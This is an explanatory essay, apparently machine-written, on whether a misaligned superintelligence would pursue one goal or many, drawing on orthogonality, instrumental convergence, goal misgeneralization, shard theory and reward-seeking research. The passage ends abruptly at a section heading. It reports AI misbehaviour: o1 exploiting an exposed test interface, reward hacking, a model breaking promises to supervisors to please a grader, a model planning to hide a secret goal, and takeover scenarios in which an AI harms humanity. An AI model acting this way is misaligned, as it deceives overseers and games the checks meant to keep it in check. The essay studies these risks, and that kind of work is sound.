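# One Goal or Many: What a Misaligned Superintelligence Would Pursue, and What Its Universe Would Be Worth

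## The paperclip maximizer and the AI with many goals

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field they care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in a 2014 book, and most writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) still uses his definition. A superintelligence would be misaligned if its goals differed, in ways that matter to people, from those its makers intended. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist and therefore turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

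The paperclip maximizer has one very simple goal. A real AI could come out of training with hundreds of unrelated wants, some of them intricate and some at odds with others. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes roughly this objection to the single-goal picture, because today's models absorb a wide range of motives from human writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the paperclip example, maintains that the number of goals was never central to the argument. The disagreement bears on whether people would survive a misaligned superintelligence, and on what its universe would be worth if they did not.

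### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For someone saving money to see Japan, the trip is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Theorists often summarise an agent's final goals in a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single score, and interpret the agent's choices as attempts to reach the highest score. The paperclip maximizer's utility function scores each outcome by the number of paperclips in it.

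A utility function can count more than one thing. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an AI scores the world by adding two points for every paperclip, three for every staple and a thousand for every giant mechanical clock. This AI has one utility function and three final goals. It would scrap a clock if that freed the material for 334 staples, because the staples are worth 1,002 points and the clock 1,000. An AI with a hundred such terms would choose in the same way, by comparing totals. So a critic can't rule out a utility function just by showing that a system has many goals.

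### The orthogonality thesis

In this literature "intelligence" usually means skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formalised in 2012, holds that any level of this skill can go with more or less any final goal. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry that Yudkowsky and others wrote for an online forum of AI safety researchers, supports the claim with a thought experiment. Aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out which plans yield the most paperclips, including the need to keep growing food. An agent could ask the same questions because it wants the paperclips themselves and not the money. On the weak form of the thesis, such an agent is possible. On the strong form, it also needs no twisted design or blind spot to keep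 it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and it can be as capable as people working for the aliens' reward.

Defenders of the thesis accept some exceptions. No agent can pursue an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Some designs are also poorly suited to some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of a general learner, can have goals only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and not about diamonds in the world.

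The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. The forum entry's most general argument shows this. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. This is good support for the possibility of a paperclip maximizer, and equally of a kind AI, but it is no evidence about which of them a particular training method will produce. The thesis would still be true if every AI that people ever build turned out gentle. It does mean that we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it will want something sensible.

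The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have defended that inference. They argued in 2021 that a superintelligence must by definition surpass humans at ethics as well as engineering, so it would reflect on its goal and see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, grants that the AI could reflect, but argues that it would judge its goal by the goal it already has. Suppose it considers switching from paperclips to preserving ecosystems. Its goal is still paperclips at that point, so it would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep its goal. The exceptions are strategic. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and might offer a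 protected heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return. The maximizer would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström allows that the reply may fail if there are moral facts that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent. The reply also assumes that the agent has a definite final goal. An AI with many half-formed and competing wants has no such goal, so the reply gives much less guidance about what that AI would do when it examined itself.

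### Instrumental convergence

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that very different final goals often call for the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom after him, argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would seek self-preservation, self-improvement and resources almost regardless of what it ultimately wanted. An AI that wants to make paperclips can't make any more if someone switches it off, would find better ways to make them if it were smarter, and needs matter and energy for each one. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to make clocks, and even to one whose goal has no physical content. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the example of an AI that wants to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and converts all the matter it can reach into computers.

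How many resources an agent wants depends on the scope of its goals. A broadly scoped goal, such as making as many clocks as possible, applies everywhere and over all time, so more resources always help. An agent that only wants a working clock in one hallway has far weaker reasons to take over a planet, though it might still use spare resources to guard the clock against ever smaller dangers. Perhaps a superintelligence would therefore acquire a modest amount of resources and stop.

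In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against this hope on commercial grounds. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds a case from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its model o1. The testers had asked the model to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test setup kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, started a fresh copy of the software and had it print the answer. The case is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence about final goals, since everything the model did served the task it was given, and a persistent problem-solver need not want anything once the problem is solved.

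### Two versions of the paperclip story

It is uncertain who invented the paperclip maximizer. Wikipedia credits a 2003 paper by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, while the current Alignment Forum entry credits a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. An older version in that entry's edit history credits conversations between the two men in about 2003. A commenter on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* found claims for both Bostrom's paper and a Yudkowsky message dated 11 March 2003, but did not resolve the question.

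Bostrom and Yudkowsky are now associated with two different paperclip stories. In the version most people know, which descends from Bostrom's paper, someone gives an AI the job of making paperclips and it does the job too well. The AI has the goal its makers gave it, but they asked for the wrong thing. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. In Yudkowsky's account, developers train a system for some other purpose, and the process leaves it with a goal they did not choose and would find meaningless, such as making tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. This is a failure of inner alignment, in which the system's goal differs from the objective used to train it.

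Yudkowsky spelled out this reading on Twitter in October 2022, and by April 2023 the forum's entry was called "squiggle maximizer". A squiggle is any small pattern of matter that an AI might want in huge numbers and that would be worthless to anyone else. Squiggles need not be small, though, and Yudkowsky has said that nickel ones as large as a solar system would be no more valuable. He guesses, very loosely, that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles.

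The evidence that he meant the inner version all along is largely his own later statements. A commenter on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* found it odd that the author of a popular blog would let a misreading of his central metaphor stand for a decade. In a 2008 example that falls somewhere between the two stories, an AI values smiles as a stand-in for human happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

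Only the first version gives a clear reason to expect a single goal. An AI that takes an instruction to make paperclips literally has one goal because the instruction names one thing. When goals develop during training, there is no obvious reason why a process that shapes a system over many tasks should leave it with only one. Yudkowsky does not predict that it will. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated and practically impossible to predict.

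### Four questions in one word

Critics often call the paperclip maximizer "monomaniacal". The word conflates how many final goals an AI has, how complicated each goal is, how broadly each applies, and how consistent the goals are with one another. These properties can vary independently, as three example minds show.

| | Number of final goals | Complexity of each | Scope of each | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
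| Paperclip maximizer | One | Very low | Everywhere, for all time | Complete |
| AI with 200 odd wants | 200 | Mixed: a certain crystal, a certain style of proof | Mixed: some concern one task or place, some have no limit | Open: the wants may add up to one score or may conflict |
| Human being | Many, and hard to count | Often high (friendship, justice), sometimes low (sweetness) | Mostly local, with a few universal concerns | Loose |

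An AI could have one complex goal or many simple ones. "Make the world as just as possible" is a single goal, but a full account of what counts as just would be very long, while an AI could have 200 goals that each fit in a line. The scope of an AI's goals is also separate from their number. An AI that wants only to keep one greenhouse at twenty degrees has a single goal, like a paperclip maximizer, but it has much less reason to want the rest of the solar system.

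Consistency, or coherence, is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one set of preferences. Imagine an AI with only three simple wants that prefers staples to paperclips, paperclips to clocks, and clocks to staples. No utility function describes it, because staples would have to score higher than themselves. The AI with 200 wants might be perfectly coherent, if it has settled how to trade each want against the others. Humans are somewhere in the middle. Häggström doubts that people have clear insight into their final goals, or that they necessarily have any.

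Yudkowsky has a different objection to the word "monomaniacal." People make no effort to arrange dust into heaps with a prime number of specks. A creature that cared only about such heaps might call people monomaniacs, fixated on love, music and food. It would be wrong, because people want many things, just not those heaps. In his view, an AI's indifference to humans would be of the same ordinary kind and wouldn't require an obsession.

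### Why many goals do not make an AI safe

A commenter in a 2024 online discussion recalled Yudkowsky writing that a superintelligence that wants to tile the universe with sixteen things (fill all the available space with copies of them) would wipe out humanity just as one that wants to tile it with a single thing would. The commenter could not find the post, so the wording is from memory, but Yudkowsky has made the same point elsewhere about an AI that wants a hundred things.

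Yudkowsky argues that a single broadly scoped goal is enough to give an AI a reason to enclose the Sun in solar collectors. If training produces a utility function with a hundred strange pieces, he writes, at least one of them probably covers so much of the world that a little more energy always helps. The other ninety-nine may be modest or local, but they do nothing to restrain the AI unless one of them favours leaving people alone.

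The size of the solar system is no protection either. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compares sparing that light to giving away $77 from a fortune of $170 billion. A billionaire does not give $77 to every stranger, because he has other uses for the money. Yudkowsky also recognises that the share is so small that an AI with any real wish to keep people alive could easily do so. About 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power every human body.

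A totally indifferent AI, on the other hand, could endanger people in several ways. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the biosphere would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to capture its energy, and that the AI could burn living matter as additional fuel. People would also be a threat to the AI, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival. All of this assumes that the AI is powerful enough to do such things.

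So the number of goals matters mainly because having more goals makes it more likely that one of them protects people. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has 200 goals and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being broadly scoped. The chance that at least one is broad is then about 98 per cent. If each goal also had a one-in-a-million chance of containing real care for people, the chance that at least one did would be one in 5,000. If the chance per goal were one in a hundred, the overall chance would be about 87 per cent, although an AI could care about people in ways they would hate.

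Yudkowsky puts the chance that any one goal leads to something valuable so low that having a hundred goals helps no more than giving monkeys a hundred attempts to type Shakespeare. Training on human text does not reassure him, because monkeys that typed with the letter patterns of English would do vastly better than ordinary monkeys and still never produce *Hamlet*. Someone who agrees with Amodei that models take their motives from human writing will put the chance much higher. Both estimates depend on how training gives an AI its goals, and neither follows from the orthogonality thesis or from instrumental convergence.

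## How training by reward produces many drives

Any goals a modern AI system has come from training, not from developers writing them in by hand. The system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes those weights. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, and a person or program (the grader) gives the attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

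### What a reward changes

In its simplest textbook form, the change after one action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable, R is the reward, and α is a small constant that keeps the steps short. A large reward therefore makes the network more likely to repeat what it just did. The formula doesn't require the network to know that rewards exist, because R only sets the size of the change.

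The adjustment strengthens the computations inside the network that made the action more probable, so they have more influence in similar situations later. Suppose a game character earns a reward for touching a coin beside a wall at the right-hand end of the screen. A computation that steers towards coins would have led to the reward, but so would one that steers towards walls, or one that simply goes right. The algorithm strengthens whichever of them contributed to the action, without any information about which one the designer intended.

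The wall and the rightward direction are proxies, things that went along with reward in training and that the system may come to pursue for their own sake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect a network to pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, because it uses simpler features or gives feedback more often. They also cite earlier work in which learners with limited experience or computing power often did better on the true objective when they trained on a proxy. So pursuing a proxy can make sense for a limited learner, as eating when hungry does for an animal that knows nothing about nutrition.

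More generally, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research states that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. This is a loose constraint, since many motivations can lead to the same behaviour during training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested the idea with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. A program generated the training levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

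Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. One way to distinguish it from plain incompetence is to compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation, the test counts this as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be. A policy that had only memorised a route scored about 0.07.

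To test whether the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the wall or just to go right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Training also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. One training run had therefore left two different proxies in the same system, going right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

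Later work reproduced the main result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small gap could just reflect better skill at avoiding lava and monsters, and the agent ran straight past coins. But the fault is easy to train away. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when only 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to fix it.

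CoinRun shows that training can instil a goal nobody chose, but the agent seems to have had only one goal. Another of Langosco's experiments is better evidence that training can instil many. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. The agent still opened chests, but it also pursued keys, which had been a means to opening them, even when they served no purpose.

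### The network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed one of these networks, which had 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese had always been in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They ran the network on about 5,000 new mazes, each with a fork where one way led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

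Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That distance shouldn't affect a network whose only goals were to reach cheese and avoid long walks, because it can't walk through walls. It looks more as if nearby cheese set off a drive to get it. The finding mostly held in more than a dozen other networks.

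The researchers also found evidence inside the network. About halfway through it, the activity of 11 out of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the network to a spot they had chosen by changing one number out of 32,768. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find.

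This is the best laboratory evidence that reward can leave a system with more than one goal. The network was small and was rewarded for only one thing. We might expect more drives in a system trained on thousands of kinds of task, but nobody has counted drives in a large language model this way.

### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online posts published a year before the maze study, argued that human values form in this way. Alex Turner worked on both. A "shard" is what this report calls a drive, an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives an example. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time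 with the friend or tell a joke. After many such events you have a friendship drive, which is active when friends are around or when you think of them.

On this account, you end up wanting to see your friends rather than wanting activity in your reward centre. An AI system can likewise be excellent at getting reward without having any goal concerning reward. One post in the series is titled "Reward is not the optimization target". *Shard theory*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, adds that a drive which earns reward becomes more likely to fire in similar situations, and that in a large network a single drive could itself be quite intelligent. Such drives might bargain with one another when they conflict.

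Shard theory's description of people is disputed. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less local. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading an argument about factory farming changes what they do in hundreds of situations where reward never shaped their behavior. A language model that can reason in words might do the same, and its drives might then be fewer and broader than shard theory suggests. The theory also gives no way to predict how many drives a training run will produce, or which ones.

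### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky made a related argument about human beings in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations, including through relatives. Yet people do not want fitness. They have no instinctive horror of condoms, and they can enjoy sex that could not lead to children. According to Yudkowsky, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. People want food, sex, friends, status, music and many other things, much of which tended to go along with having surviving descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

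Evolution is the only optimisation process known to have produced minds as capable as ours, and it gave them many goals while selecting by a single criterion. But one case is weak evidence, and the analogy with AI is loose. Quintin Pope, Turner's main collaborator on shard theory, wrote a post in the same series titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". Evolution selects genes, which build brains that then learn during their lifetimes, and that learning resembles what reinforcement learning does to a network more closely than evolution does.

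I think a more important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Evolution could hardly give them a desire for something their brains couldn't represent. By the time a language model begins reinforcement learning, it has usually read a large part of the internet, including descriptions of reinforcement learning, reward and graders, so it has a concept of what its training selects for.

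### The goals forecast in AI 2027

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. One of its supplements, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), tries to predict the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary AI that can do the work of a human research engineer. It lists six candidates. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each candidate was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent because several candidates can be right at once.

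| Candidate | What Agent-3 would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written goals | What the company's specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended goals | What the developers meant, even where the text differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted goals | An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | High scores, or whatever would have earned them | 50% | 5% | 20% |
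| Proxies | Things that went along with reward, including generally useful ones such as knowledge and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | For example, motives from fiction or from moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | Several goals at once, traded off against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

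All three expected a mixture. The argument for a weighted compromise is that training pushes in several directions at once, and people pulled in several directions often balance their aims. For example, someone with both personal and altruistic goals might give 10 per cent of their income to charity and spend dozens of hours a year choosing the recipients. Kokotajlo thought an if-else compromise was twice as likely as a weighted one. He compares it to a company that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. A company that weighed relief against profit would already be donating to disasters elsewhere.

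The forecast also describes how agentic training, in which the AI carries out long tasks on its own, could corrupt goals that began well. An AI that starts out honest might gradually adopt a looser idea of honesty, because strict honesty slows it down. It might learn to gather resources because that helps it serve its users. Working out that reason every time takes computation, so training would gradually remove the step and leave a plain desire for resources. The agent that collected useless keys is a small example of this. Kokotajlo also imagines an AI that trained on thousands of computer games and came to like making scores go up. A shiny score counter in its office messaging software would somewhat distract it from its work.

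He overstates one piece of evidence when he says the maze network learned to go to the top-right corner and look for cheese only once it got there. In the study by Mini and colleagues, the network often went to cheese elsewhere in the maze.

The AI 2027 scenario needed a definite answer, so its AI ends up wanting generally useful things such as knowledge and power for their own sake. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The team had begun by admitting that they did not know what the AI would want and writing out hypotheses. In the scenario, the AI first has several competing drives, and it settles on its final goal when it becomes capable enough to ask how they fit together.

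### Could the score become the only goal?

The main argument for a single goal starts from the same mechanism. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the right-hand end in a few levels was enough to break the link between reward and running right. Varied training weakens any proxy that earns reward in only some tasks, and companies now train language models on an enormous variety of tasks. Collecting keys earns reward in some games and writing tidy code does in some programming exercises, but doing whatever the grader rewards earns it in every task. Long and varied training might therefore remove the drives that help only in some tasks and leave an AI that cares about its score.

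Kokotajlo similarly argues that an AI that wants anything other than reward will sometimes score lower in training than an AI obsessed with reward would, and that training will then push it toward wanting reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, adds that reward is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary reasoning. An AI that wants to build clocks must work out that scoring well now will help it build clocks later, whereas an AI that wants a high score can skip that step.

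But the Redwood essay points out that these considerations support a whole family of goals equally well. For example, wanting to receive reward and wanting to do whatever would have earned reward in training lead to different actions once training has stopped, or if the AI can rewrite the code that scores it. So even if the argument is right, it does not establish which single goal to expect.

Kokotajlo also lists several objections. Training has a finite number of steps, and situations in which pursuing some other goal would lower the AI's score may be too rare to matter. People's brains learn from reward, yet few people are obsessed with their own reward circuitry, and the closest examples are drug addicts. He adds that reward can't shape what an AI does in situations unlike any in its training. I find the first objection stronger than the comparison with people, because most people don't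 hear of their reward circuitry until their values have largely formed.

### Reward hacking: a general wish or a set of habits?

Reward hacking is getting reward by a route the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent does something that satisfies the rule but misses its purpose. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but a bug in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. Neither kind shows that an agent wants reward. An agent that found a bug by accident and earned points for it would keep using the bug even if it had no concept of points. Such habits should appear mainly in tasks like those where they formed, while an agent that wants reward should pursue it in new tasks too and change its behavior as its beliefs about what earns reward change.

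There is some evidence that cheating learned on one task carries over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a small test environment to study how models learn to reward-hack, then gave the same models ordinary programming problems. They cheated there too, though less often on LeetCode's hard algorithm puzzles than on the easier HumanEval problems. The study attributes this difference to cheating being harder on hard problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this carryover portable proxy optimization, in which the model no longer depends on one loophole and increasingly follows whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to exploit. But a general habit of looking for shortcuts in code would produce the same results.

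The effects of reward hacking spread further beyond coding in some experiments than in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to reward-hack on coding tasks, then asked them unrelated questions that tend to bring out malicious answers. On the main measure, 0 per cent of the answers were misaligned. However, the researchers found more activity in an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters, which they took as a possible early warning. Later in 2025, an Anthropic study found much broader misalignment after reward hacking.

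The most direct test so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for deception. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't work well as a test, because a capable model may recognise it as one. In one transcript the model chose what the user wanted, and its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.

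So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They did this with snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering. The run included no safety training. With an early snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the other copy 24 per cent. With a late snapshot the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any invented documents, which suggests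 that it already behaved as if completion was what counted.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as double or single quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed little during training. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

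A set of local habits can't easily explain these results. The invented documents changed the models' behaviour without ever showing them how to act in the tests, so the models must have been using an idea of what the grader wants. The trend also fits the argument that more reinforcement learning favours pursuing the score. More varied training, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, may fail here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score as well as an honest one on any new training task, so training will have nothing to correct.

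Still, the results don't show a single dominant goal. The effect varied between tests, and the trend comes from one model's training run. In the tests designed to bring it out, the two o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but just try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. This would be Kokotajlo's if-else compromise, with the score as one goal among several. The test also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

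I think the evidence points to a broad drive to win the grader's approval, which grows with training and exists alongside other drives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reaches a similar judgement, describing the misalignment of present models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembling a desire to do well in training and evaluations.

The wishes a model has when reinforcement learning begins may also affect which ones training strengthens. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a harmless wish for high scores before that training starts. If the model then cheats, training might strengthen this wish instead of a more dangerous one, and developers could later satisfy it easily.

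## Motives learned from human writing

A language model trains on an enormous amount of human text before developers start rewarding its behavior. The people who wrote that text, and the characters they invented, want many different things. Several researchers at Anthropic think that today's models get most of their motives from this text, and that later training mainly selects among those motives and adjusts them. This is a different reason from shard theory's to expect an AI with many goals, because the variety comes from the text and would exist even if developers rewarded only one thing.

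### From predicting text to playing a character

In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads the start of a document and estimates what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true continuation more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting well requires understanding motives. Their example is a short story completed by a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that had only been pre-trained. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a network must keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

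The same is true of a political speech or a quarrel on a web forum. After pre-training, the network can therefore write as many different people, real and fictional, each with their own wants. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas, and they compare the network to an author who must understand the psychology of every character in a story. An author can write a jealous man well without being jealous, so at this stage it makes little sense to ask what the network itself wants.

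Post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning described in the previous section, turns the network into a product. Developers give the network dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network writes the Assistant's lines. Training makes helpful and accurate lines more likely and harmful or mistaken ones less likely. According to the persona selection model, this mostly refines the network's picture of who the Assistant is, including its preferences and goals. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

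A strict version of the idea treats training as an update of probabilities:

new weight of character c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c)

Here x is the request, y is the answer that training reinforced, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that character c would give that answer. Suppose a network gives 98 per cent of the weight to an honest programmer, who would hide a security flaw in someone's code one time in a thousand, and 2 per cent to a malicious one, who would do so half the time. After training reinforces a single answer with a hidden flaw, the malicious programmer has about 91 per cent of the weight. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches the network some new things.

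The looser version explains some behaviour that no developer would deliberately reward. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. In another case, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training favoured paperclips. More likely, the network had learned that the Assistant was an AI and gave it the kind of secret that AIs have in stories, which would make the paperclip maximizer one of the characters that models learn from human writing.

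Lu and colleagues found further evidence in the internal activity of several models, where one direction tracks how much the model is behaving as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters of that type. Pushing a model's activity toward the other end can make it stop identifying as an AI.

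### Training on bad code

If training selects a character, then training on one narrow kind of behaviour should change everything else that goes with that character. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example, which they called emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples were about people, politics or AI.

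The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, it gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time. In some answers it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave users malicious advice or admired leading Nazis.

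The control conditions rule out several simple explanations. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so extra training on code was not the cause. Almost none of the misalignment appeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the answers contained the same flawed code. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so more often than the insecure-code model, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. In another experiment, the training examples contained flaws only when the request included a particular trigger, and the resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

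These changes are hard to describe as the acquisition of a goal. Hiding flaws in code does nothing to bring about AI rule, and neither has much to do with choosing dinner guests. But the same sort of person would do all of them, as the persona selection model predicts. The request for a security class matters for the same reason, because a teacher can write flawed code as an example without malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. Most of the model's answers were still ordinary, though, and it could be a villain when given one trigger and normal without it.

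OpenAI's study of persona features, in which models trained to cheat on coding tasks showed no misalignment on the main measure, also looked for the mechanism behind misalignment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of thing. Several features were more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o than in the original model. The one with the strongest effect also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

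So the training had mostly strengthened something that was already in the network. A single feature controlled many behaviours, and Chen and colleagues later found that a similar direction for "evil" breaks down into smaller parts, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. One adjustment inside a network can therefore add many motives at once, which affects how one counts them.

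### Cheating in real training environments

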